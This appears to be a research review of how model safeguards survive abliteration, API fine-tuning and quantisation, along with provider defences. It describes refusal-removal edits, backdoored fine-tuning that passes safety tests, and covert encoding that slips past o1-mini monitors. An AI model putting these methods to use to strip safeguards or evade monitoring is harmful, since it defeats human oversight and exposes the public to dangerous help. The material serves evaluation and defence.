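They measured knowledge and compliance separately. They tested knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test that stands in for weapons-related knowledge but whose questions are generally harmless. They counted the model's most probable option as its answer, so refusals could not lower its accuracy. To measure compliance, they asked open-ended questions about biological weapons and counted how many the model answered. They multiplied accuracy by compliance to get a score for "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between this score with the safeguards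 removed and with them intact.

Removing the safeguards had little effect on the models' knowledge but greatly increased their compliance. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, though Llama 3.3 70B answered more, while the tampered models answered up to 95%.

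The gap widens with size because refusal hides more knowledge in larger models. If the smallest model (1 billion weights) and the largest (405 billion) both answered 5% of the questions, their scores would be about 0.03 and 0.04. If both answered 95%, the scores would be 0.52 and 0.81. Someone who tested only the original versions would therefore see almost no difference between the two models. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same widening gap in the Qwen 2.5 family, so a test of the released model can become more misleading as models get larger.

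The score is a rough measure of capability. The WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing and never refused would score about 0.25. A model might also do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in the test, in which case the score would overstate its capability.

The multiple-choice test also missed some of the damage from fine-tuning. When another model graded answers to harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliteration left answer quality about the same. Dombrowski and colleagues could not abliterate the 405B model with their setup, so its result comes only from fine-tuning an 8-bit version.

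A large gap also doesn't show how much harm would follow from removing the safeguards. Someone who gets a correct answer about a pathogen still has to obtain the pathogen, grow it and use it without being noticed. An experiment on a model can't measure how much the answer would help with those steps.

### Editing newer models

Abliteration requires no training, and the trivia results suggest that it can do less damage than fine-tuning. But a developer of editing tools has claimed that the method increasingly fails on recent models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this claim in November 2026 by editing five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer model.

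Young used three methods that remove one or more refusal directions, and a fourth, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), on the pair of small Qwen models. The tool developer had proposed ARA for newer models. It adjusts the weights so that the model's internal outputs for harmful requests become more like those for harmless ones, without looking for a refusal direction.

Young gave each method 100 attempts per model and kept the attempt with the fewest refusals, as long as the edit had not shifted the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts by more than a set amount. An automatic judge then counted refusals on a separate set of 972 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage refused by the older and the newer model in each pair. The last column gives the results for the most effective edit of each model.

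| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based edits, average | ARA | Lowest after any edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 77 → 90 | 31 → 42 | 6 → 40 | 4 → 14 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88 → 89 | 61 → 66 | 27 → 1 | 27 → 1 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83 → 84 | 21 → 58 | 13 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 56 → 74 | 14 → 13 | 5 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 72 → 88 | 25 → 42 | 5 → 19 | 5 → 18 |

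OLMo fits the tool developer's claim best. Before editing, the two models refused about equally often. Removing directions left far more refusals in the newer one, while ARA worked about as well on both. In the Gemma pair, ARA was much more effective on the newer model. In the larger Qwen pair, ARA was less effective on the newer model, leaving 40% of requests refused, compared with 6% in the older one. Mistral Small hardly changed.

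Most of these differences are uncertain because Young ran each search only once on the larger models. When Young repeated the searches on the small Qwen pair, the refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2, and the 14-point rise under ARA disappeared. Among the four larger pairs, only the OLMo increase under direction-based editing exceeded both of Young's estimates of this run-to-run variation. The results also depended on the choice of requests. Gemma's small increase under direction-based editing came entirely from requests for malicious code, and on the public test sets the newer Gemma refused less than the older one.

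The last column matters most to someone determined to remove refusals. On that measure, the newer Qwen and OLMo models were somewhat harder to edit, but none of the newer models still refused more than 18% of requests after editing. Edits that other people had already published removed more refusals. One edited version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of requests, and one of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7%. Both behaved less like the original models than Young's versions did, but their average scores on ability tests were within a point of the originals'.

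A lower refusal rate does not always help the attacker. When the larger edited models did not refuse, a second classifier judged about three quarters of their answers harmful, so the rest were presumably evasive, useless or safe. One modified edit of Gemma 4 cut refusals by a further 20 points but also cut average ability by 21 points, including a 53-point loss on a coding test. The edit had stayed within the limit on first-token changes, so that limit was evidently a poor guide to ability.

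For the larger models, the searches took a median of 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with ARA.

### A trillion-weight model

The largest open-weight models are many times bigger than any of these. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited 24 models, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. They work for Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model for authorised hacking, and they tried to remove only the refusals about cybersecurity.

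On Hadetskyi and colleagues' own test, the edited Kimi K2 refused 7% of cybersecurity requests, down from 100%. It still refused every request for explicit content and 75% of those about violence, but only 44% of those about violating privacy. The effect was much weaker on public benchmarks, where refusals of cybercrime requests fell from 88% to 51%. The team observed that edited models complied most readily with requests similar to those used to find the refusal direction. The 7% figure therefore probably overstates how thoroughly the edit removed refusals across cybersecurity as a whole.

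None of the 24 models lost more than 2.8 percentage points on MMLU, so editing can remove a large share of refusals at this scale too, with little measured loss of general knowledge. The two sets of results support the earlier evidence that refusal has some internal structure, because the edit affected some subjects much more than others.

The same procedure barely reduced refusal in several models, and size did not explain which ones. Refusal fell by up to 38.9 points in Qwen3 8B, by 1.4 in Qwen3 14B, and not at all in Mistral Large. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that the type of safety training was a better predictor than size.

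But a model that resists one procedure may not resist another. Hadetskyi and colleagues classed a 24-billion-weight Mistral Small model as resistant, while Young's edits of Mistral Small 3.2, a closely related model of the same size, reduced refusals from 74% to 4%. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusals from models that resisted theirs, though only across all subjects at once.

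This asymmetry applies to tampering experiments in general. A successful attempt proves that someone with the weights can defeat the safeguard, but a failed one may only mean that the researchers used the wrong method or stopped too early. The best result to date is therefore a lower bound on what is possible. The researchers' success rate also can't be used to estimate how often people tamper with models outside the laboratory, because researchers tamper with every model they study. That estimate requires data on the models people share and use.

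### Side effects on unrelated decisions

An abliterated model can keep the original's knowledge and still make different choices. Ability tests therefore only partly support the assumption, which users may make, that the model is the original without the refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this assumption with share-price predictions, a task unrelated to harmful requests.

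Fafuła compared one Gemma 4 model and one Qwen3 model with abliterated versions of both from the same maker. For each of 18 weeks, all four models received identical briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted whether each share would rise or fall. They made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

The edited models were more optimistic than their originals. Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and Qwen 7.4 points more often. Each edited model saw the same information as its original, and the difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market can't explain it. The extra optimism also didn't reflect any skill at picking shares.

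On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. The Gemma change is tiny, but the difference suggests that an edit's side effects in one model can't be predicted from its side effects in another. Qwen also became much more likely to choose a forecast period longer than one week. All the models still answered in the required format, so a basic instruction-following check would not have caught these changes.

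This result comes from one task, in Polish, with edited models from one maker. Fafuła notes that the maker's procedure is not fully public, so something other than the removal of refusal might have contributed. The greater optimism could also be part of a general tendency to be positive or agreeable.

Isolating the effect of the weights took some care. The edited Gemma model came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła discarded the first results and reran the model with the original template. An earlier pilot, which compared versions quantised by different methods, had seemed to show that abliteration made models less doubtful. With both versions in their published 16-bit format, the edited Gemma instead reported slightly lower confidence than the original.

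## Experiments on fine-tuning through a provider's API

Customers of a fine-tuning API can change a model's weights only through the provider, so they can't use abliteration or any training method the provider doesn't offer. The provider sees the data first, runs the training, keeps the resulting model and handles every later request. *Surgery* (2026), a proposal for defending these services, notes that this control also makes the provider wholly responsible for safety.

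### Harmful, obedient and harmless training data

Soon after OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested how well its refusals survived fine-tuning (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They also fine-tuned the open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat on the same kinds of data. Before and after each fine-tuning run, they gave the model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5.

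Some jobs used 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Others used 10 examples with no harmful content, written to make the model put obedience first. The rest used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. The table shows the percentage of replies that got the worst rating before and after fine-tuning.

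| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 10 obedience examples | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The starting figures differ because each kind of data had its own system prompt, which was the same before and after training. The obedience figures are the highest across several lengths of training.

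The job with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI's prices, and 100 examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only a little, to 91.8%. But fine-tuning on harmless data matters more for most customers, because it weakened the models' safety without anyone attacking them. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high school students and assumes the original model's safety training will carry over.

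Hossain and colleagues' later tests on open-weight models also found that harmless data weakens refusals, but they searched for the worst result. Qi and colleagues made one training pass through each harmless dataset with standard settings, so their figures are probably closer to what a well-meaning customer would get. More aggressive settings weakened refusals further in Llama 2. But two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, mostly contain examples of a model doing what a user asks, so training on other material, such as a clinic's discharge letters, might do less damage.

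Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget some of its safety training while it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse. If safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, either effect could weaken refusals quickly.

### Screening the data and constraining the training

A provider can screen the fine-tuning data, constrain the training, test the new model before release, and filter and monitor its use. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on GPT-4 that defeated a defence with all four layers. Each layer stops some attacks, but this result is a good reason not to treat them as a guarantee.

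Screening works best on openly harmful data. OpenAI screened uploads in 2023, but its check flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples. Its separate moderation tool flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. When Qi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to apply the usage policy, it flagged all 100. However, neither GPT-4 nor the other tools flagged any of the ten obedience examples, and ordinary harmless data contains nothing for a screen to find. Screening also means inspecting customers' data, which may be confidential.

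A provider can try to limit the loss of safety by adding its own examples of refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding ten to the obedience examples lowered the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. The method helped least with the harmless Alpaca data, perhaps because the refusals made up a smaller share of that much larger dataset. There, 1,000 refusals lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%, and 500 did slightly better. In every case the model remained less safe than the original.

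Other defences, such as the penalty on the first few tokens described earlier, change the training procedure. *Antibody* (2026) tries to reduce the influence of harmful examples on the weights. Both *Antibody* and *Surgery* assume that the customer's data mixes harmful and benign examples. This is reasonable for many attacks, but it doesn't cover the obedience examples or the well-meaning customer whose data is all harmless.

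*Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing defences of this kind collapse under persistent fine-tuning. Customers may be able to keep fine-tuning a model even if each job is short. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, they can take an OpenAI model they have already fine-tuned and train it again on new examples.

### Testing the model before release

Testing the finished model can detect a loss of refusals whatever caused it, so it is the most useful check when the training data is harmless. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, describes simulated conversations with each fine-tuned model. Customers can't deploy a model that gives too many harmful replies, and they can't change the thresholds.

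The choice of questions limits what such a test can find. Microsoft's page lists violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm as its categories. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, safety weakened most consistently on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. A test restricted to Microsoft's categories could miss much of that loss. A test using OpenAI's 13 categories, which include advice on illicit acts, should catch more.

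A customer can also train a harmful model to pass a provider's safety tests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they included certain words. The model's harmfulness rate was 63.3% with those words and 4.2% without them, not far above the original model's 1.8%. A provider that tested the model only on requests without the words would probably have released it.

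*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes a more thorough test. The researchers gave an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could question both models, run a harmfulness test and write code, for example to decode disguised text. It then rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. The researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of 13 jobs, of which eight were attacks that had got past ordinary moderation and five were benign.

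With all its tools, the agent caught the attacks in 56.2% of audits at a false positive rate of 1%. A version that could only run the standard harmfulness test caught 19.4%, and one that could only look at the training data caught 23.1%. Comparing the data with the model's behaviour evidently catches many attacks that either check alone would miss.

The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it looks because it assumes a 1% false positive rate, which is one false alarm in only 100 audits of benign jobs. With no false alarms allowed, the full version caught only 6.2% of the attacks, while a version with fewer tools caught 45.3%. The audits covered five benign jobs, which is too few to show which version a provider should use.

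Even if the agent wrongly flagged only 1% of honest jobs, reviewing the flags could be a burden. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs and one in 1,000 is malicious. The agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and flag about 1,000 honest ones, and somebody would have to review every flag before blocking a customer. Some flags on honest jobs would still be useful, because Egler and colleagues attribute part of the agent's errors to real weaknesses in models produced by benign jobs. They describe subtle, unintended losses of safety as an unsolved problem.

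### Filtering and monitoring use

After a fine-tuned model is deployed, a filter can still block its harmful replies. But the filter has to recognise them as harmful, and an attacker may have trained the model to disguise its answers.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, tested a monitor that used o1-mini, an OpenAI model, prompted to look for policy violations and suspicious exchanges. Two earlier attacks that used disguised text had mostly succeeded without the monitor. When it was added, the monitor and GPT-4o's own refusals together blocked roughly 66% to 77% of the exchanges.

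Davies and colleagues then argued that checks of this kind are limited in principle if they assess each training example or query alone. Providers allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as requests to translate it. Models also word ordinary answers in different ways. Fine-tuning can attach a private meaning to the choice of wording, much as two friends could agree that a postcard about rain means yes and one about sunshine means no, without either postcard being suspicious. A check limited to a single exchange can't distinguish an attacker's from an honest customer's, so it can't stop the attacker without also blocking honest use.

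Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's fine-tuning service with multiple-choice questions on forbidden subjects. Even when the monitor checked for both violations and suspicious exchanges, the fine-tuned GPT-4o models gave 82% to 100% of the correct answers without being blocked. They attributed the occasional blocks to errors by the monitor.

This is a narrow channel, since choosing one of four options conveys at most two bits. Davies and colleagues did not test longer answers, and they say that other attacks are more practical. The experiment is better evidence of what these checks can guarantee than of how people are likely to misuse a service.

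Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the argument applies only to checks that examine one item at a time. A provider can also look for patterns across a dataset, a series of queries or several accounts. One innocent-looking item reveals nothing, but a hundred that match the answers to a hundred known questions would be hard to explain. Egler and colleagues' agent does some of this, because it examines the dataset as a whole and compares the two models. It caught some attacks whose examples all looked innocent individually, but Egler and colleagues did not test it on Davies and colleagues' attack.

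Searching for patterns takes more resources than checking single items and can produce more false alarms. It may also get harder as attackers adapt. Davies and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could learn to spread the hidden signal over more wordings with little loss of accuracy, which would make any one pattern fainter.

Providers have account information that these experiments left out. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), companies that resell Gemini have been able since 11 November 2026 to label each request with an anonymous identifier for the person who made it. Google can then trace violations to one person instead of acting against the reseller's whole project. The labels should also make it easier to connect one person's requests, if the reseller supplies them.

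### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) reported attack success rates of 57% against GPT-4o and 72% against Claude Haiku in *No, of Course I Can!*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. OpenAI paid them a $2,000 bounty, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability. Such figures date quickly because a provider can change its checks at any time, and a report like this gives it reason to. Qi and colleagues also told OpenAI about their results before publication, and warned that the company might add protections that were absent during their tests.

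OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions, so the 2023 experiment can't be repeated. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service in stages. Since 2 July 2026, even organisations that had fine-tuned before can't start a job unless they have used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days.

Other companies still sell fine-tuning, but mostly for models at least a generation behind their best. Google made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, ten days after it released Gemini 4 Carbon. Google Cloud didn't mention fine-tuning in its November announcements of the Gemini 4 models. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers supply the data and can adjust the number of passes through it, the size of the training steps and the size of the added matrices. The resulting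 model runs on Google's servers.

Microsoft lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, smaller versions of both, and o4-mini for fine-tuning. It closed GPT-4o fine-tuning to new customers after 31 March 2026. It offers the August 2025 version of GPT-5 only in a private preview, and OpenAI is due to remove that version from its own API on 11 December 2026.

Amazon's service, Bedrock, is further behind in the Claude models it offers for fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. The other language models listed are Llama models and Amazon's own Nova models. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, which covers training by reward instead of by example, lists Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B.

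For open-weight models like these, the provider's checks can keep a well-meaning customer from accidentally making the model less safe, but a determined attacker can avoid the checks by downloading the same weights. Attackers can't download Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google serves only from its own systems. If a customer fine-tunes away the model's refusals, Google still has its external safeguards, and it can change the service for every customer once somebody reports an attack.

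## Before-and-after comparisons of quantised models

People who run an open-weight model on a laptop or phone usually use a 4-bit copy, which is about a quarter the size of the 16-bit original and nearly as capable. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that a third party has often made the copy with a single command, and that users usually check only its capability. Quantisation changes the weights after the developer has finished testing, so researchers have compared models before and after it.

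### How rounding can flip a choice

Suppose a group of four weights is −0.60, −0.13, 0.22 and 0.90. A 4-bit format has 16 values. If the software spaces them evenly from −0.60 to 0.90, they are 0.10 apart, and the weights round to −0.60, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.90. When every input is 1, the output is the sum of the weights, which rises from 0.39 to 0.40. Rounding would therefore change a choice that depends on whether the sum exceeds 0.395. An 8-bit format has 256 values, about 0.006 apart over the same range. The sum would then be about 0.388, and the choice would stay the same.

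A real model has billions of rounding errors, and many of them cancel out. The remaining error matters most when two possible next tokens are nearly tied. If a reply is almost equally likely to begin with a refusal or with an answer, a tiny error can change which one it begins with, and the rest of the reply follows from that beginning.

The main formats differ in how they choose the rounded values. The simplest method takes the nearest allowed value, as above, with a separate grid for each small group of weights. Storing the grids also takes space, so a 4-bit format with groups of 64 uses about 4.5 bits per weight. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It offers sizes from about 2 to 8 bits per weight, and Q4_K_M is a common 4-bit version.

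AWQ and GPTQ usually produce 4-bit weights, and both use calibration data, which is sample text that the software runs through the model. AWQ finds the inputs that matter most and rescales the weights so that rounding affects those inputs less. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the rounding errors. The calibration data is often general text such as Wikipedia articles, so calibration isn't aimed specifically at preserving refusals.

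### Good quality, fewer refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a quantised model that has kept its general quality can be assumed to have kept its safety. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, 45 of them quantised, from six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. Kadadekar measured quality mainly by comparing the models' answers with reference texts, and safety by testing refusals, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

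In nine of the quantised builds, quality fell by less than two percentage points or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −62 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −23 |
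| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −21 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −14 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12 |

Someone who checked only quality would probably have approved all nine. Other quality measures were no better substitutes for safety tests. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, and in all 36 pairings the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

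As scored by a judge model, refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points in GGUF builds with 4 bits or more, by up to 8.2 points at 3 bits and by up to 16.4 points at 2 bits. However, one of the six 4-bit builds failed Kadadekar's overall safety check.

The contrast between GGUF and the other two formats may not come entirely from rounding. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds through llama.cpp but used separate software for AWQ and for GPTQ. It would also be strange for rounding to raise quality by eight points, so something else may have changed in the Llama 3.2 1B builds. The size of the losses also depends on the measure. The largest change in any GPTQ build was 51 points based on the judge model's labels, not 68. The basic finding is more reliable than the exact figures, because all nine builds stayed in the danger category after a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies.

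Builds that lost refusals also tended to begin their replies in more varied ways, instead of with a few stock phrases. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens. Kadadekar combined four measures of this kind into a warning score. It flagged all nine builds and a tenth borderline one, and cleared 23 of the 45. But Kadadekar tuned the score on these builds, so it might do worse on others.

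### Separating the rounding error from noise

Kaya asked whether 4-bit quantisation changes refusal because of the particular errors it introduces, or because any disturbance of that size would. The study compared Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B with their quantised copies. Kaya pre-registered the main tests, writing them and the decision rules down before collecting the data. This makes it harder to select a striking result afterwards, but the plan was kept in a private repository rather than a public registry.

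An 8-bit copy of each model served as a control and assigned almost the same probabilities to reference text as the original. But on 562 harmful requests, only 7% to 35% of the copies' replies matched the originals' exactly, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of requests. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the overall rates moved by at most 1.2 points. Rerunning the original models produced identical text, so the differences came from the rounding. A changed verdict on one request is therefore weak evidence that quantisation has made a model more or less safe.

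The same test began each reply with eight tokens of a compliant answer, a technique called prefill, and measured how often the model went on to produce harmful content. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B produced it for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. The other two models showed no significant change. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without seeing which model had written each reply, and estimated a much larger rise for Qwen2.5 of 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. Most replies hit a length limit. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to deliver what the user asked for, while the judge tended to count it only if the harmful content itself appeared.

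Kaya also gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts and let them begin their own replies. This time Llama's behaviour changed. The original fulfilled 45.0% of the requests, and the 4-bit copy fulfilled 10.3 percentage points fewer. The copy also refused 15.2% of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, up from 9.5%, so better recognition of harm does not fully explain the drop. Kaya had not registered the comparison on harmless requests in advance, so it is weaker evidence.

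To find the cause of the two shifts, Kaya built altered versions of the 16-bit models. The rounding error is the rounded weight minus the original, so the errors in the earlier example are 0, +0.03, −0.02 and 0. One version reversed the sign of every error, which in the example would give a sum of 0.38 instead of 0.40. Three versions shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, which can change a real model's output because each weight multiplies a different input. Three others replaced the errors with random noise of the same size. Another version halved the real errors, and one doubled them. The table shows each version's change from the original in percentage points.

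| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, harmful continuations | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real errors, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Real errors, halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real errors, doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, random errors of the same size barely moved either model, which suggests that a disturbance of that size is not enough to explain why Qwen2.5 became more compliant. The effect of the real errors did grow with their size. The reversed errors had no significant effect on their own, but both reversed builds differed clearly from the real ones. This is good evidence that the direction of each shift depended on the specific rounding error. It is less clear how much of Llama's shift depended on it, because individual random versions moved Llama by anything from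 −7.3 to +6.5 points and the three shuffled versions averaged about half the real shift.

Halving the errors barely changed Llama's probabilities on reference text, but the share of jailbreaks it fulfilled fell by 5.8 points. A developer who checked only how well the model predicts text would probably have missed this drop.

Other 4-bit formats produced different results. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's. The GGUF format Q4_K_M didn't shift either model significantly. It uses 5 bits per weight in practice. The extra bit doesn't explain its result with Qwen2.5, because another format with 5 bits per weight did shift that model. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, and otherwise testing each build against the original model.

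### Why audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by more than 20 points with each format. Kaya found no significant change with AWQ and a 5.2-point drop in fulfilled jailbreaks with GPTQ. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Kadadekar's figures are for ordinary harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. The studies also used different conversion software, and two AWQ builds of the same model can have different weights. Different settings or calibration text produce different rounding errors, which on Kaya's evidence can shift the same model's safety in different directions.

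The size of the shift depends on the choice of requests, even for a single build. When Kaya started Qwen2.5's replies with a generic "Sure, here is", the shift shrank from 6.2 to 4.3 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. When replies to the jailbreak prompts started the same way, the model showed no significant shift.

Results also vary with the model and the judge. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, quantised two small Qwen3 models in three ways. Before quantisation, the 4B model fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests. Simple 4-bit rounding raised this to 19.0%, while AWQ lowered it to 11.0%. Those rates correspond to 44, 57 and 33 of 300 requests, so chance could explain some of the difference. A different judge put the unquantised 4B model's rate at 35.9% on requests from the same benchmark, although the set-ups may have differed in other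 ways.

In the 1.7B model, simple 4-bit rounding raised the compliance rate from 56.7% to 77.6%, but this probably overstates the danger because the share of incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%. In one example from Agnihotri and colleagues, a user asked for an insult and the model got stuck repeating itself. A reply like that isn't a refusal, but it is of little use to an attacker.

Some audits find that quantisation causes almost no change in safety. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, using another common quantisation tool. On 313 forbidden requests, the share of harmful replies changed by at most 2.9 percentage points at 8 or 4 bits, and at 4 bits it didn't rise in any model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier audits and calls the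 evidence on quantising models after training inconclusive. One of those audits found that larger models behaved more consistently across quantisation methods than smaller ones.

An unchanged average can also hide many changed answers. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 75% before and after quantisation, although 15% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. Similarly, a model with an unchanged refusal rate could have started answering some dangerous requests and stopped answering others. The rate alone would not show whether the requests it now answers are more dangerous than the ones it now refuses.

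All four audits described in detail here used models with at most 9 billion weights, so it is unclear how much quantisation affects refusals in models a hundred times that size. Other models also labelled nearly all the replies in these audits. Where Kaya could compare model and human labels, the judge model classed 21% of Qwen2.5's replies as harmful, while Kaya, the only human labeller, classed 38% as harmful.

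### An intact refusal direction is not enough

Comparing refusal directions before and after quantisation can miss a collapse in refusals, though it is quicker than reading thousands of replies. Kadadekar found that the directions in the AWQ and GPTQ builds all had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the originals, even in builds whose refusals had collapsed.

The cosine between the refusal directions before and after quantisation measures how closely they align, but not how far along them a request lies. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a dangerous chemistry question was at (3, 4) and the refusal direction was (0, 1). Suppose the model refuses when the second number exceeds 3. If rounding moves the question to (3, 2.5), the model will answer it, even if the refusal direction is unchanged and the cosine is 1.

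Measuring how far a model moves along the refusal direction helps only a little in predicting whether it will comply. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding moved Qwen2.5 away from refusal and Llama slightly towards it, which matches their behaviour. But several other altered versions of Qwen2.5 moved nearly as far without becoming more compliant. Later layers turn the signal into words, and rounding changes those layers too.

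Prosvirnin and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they measured how well a model's internal state separated dangerous requests from harmless ones before it replied. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Quantising Qwen3 1.7B to 4 bits lowered the score from about 0.90 to 0.85, but the share of harmful replies also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. None of these internal measurements can replace testing the quantised model's behaviour.

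### Repairs

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the original model to repair its quantised copy. Both models answer the same prompts, and further training teaches the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own. The method updates only the weights that score highest for safety, although these were 60% of the weights in the main experiments. On a 4-bit Llama 2 7B, the repair took 1.2 hours of GPU time and cut the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the original model.

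The 42.2% probably includes a good deal of damage from fine-tuning. It closely matches Chen and colleagues' result for QLoRA, which combines quantisation with fine-tuning, here on harmless conversations. QLoRA produced 42.3% at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits, so the extra precision hardly helped. AWQ is a better test of rounding itself because it doesn't involve fine-tuning. At a sampling temperature of 0.95, AWQ raised the attack success rate from the original model's 29.8% to 37.1%, and a version of the repair brought it back down to 30.6%. That version kept the weights most important to safety at 16 bits, so it saved less memory.

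Another approach is to protect safety during quantisation. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, start from the observation that standard methods try to reproduce the original model's outputs as a whole, so they give no special weight to the few tokens that safety training changed most. Their method compares the quantised model with both the safety-trained original and its base model. It minimises

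L = D(safety-trained, quantised) − 0.75 × D(base, quantised),

where D measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ. The first term pulls the quantised model towards the safety-trained one. The second pushes it away from the base model, but only on the 500 tokens where the two reference models disagree most. If the safety-trained model opens a reply with a refusal 90% of the time and the base model does so 20% of the time, a quantised model that drifts towards 20% incurs a penalty.

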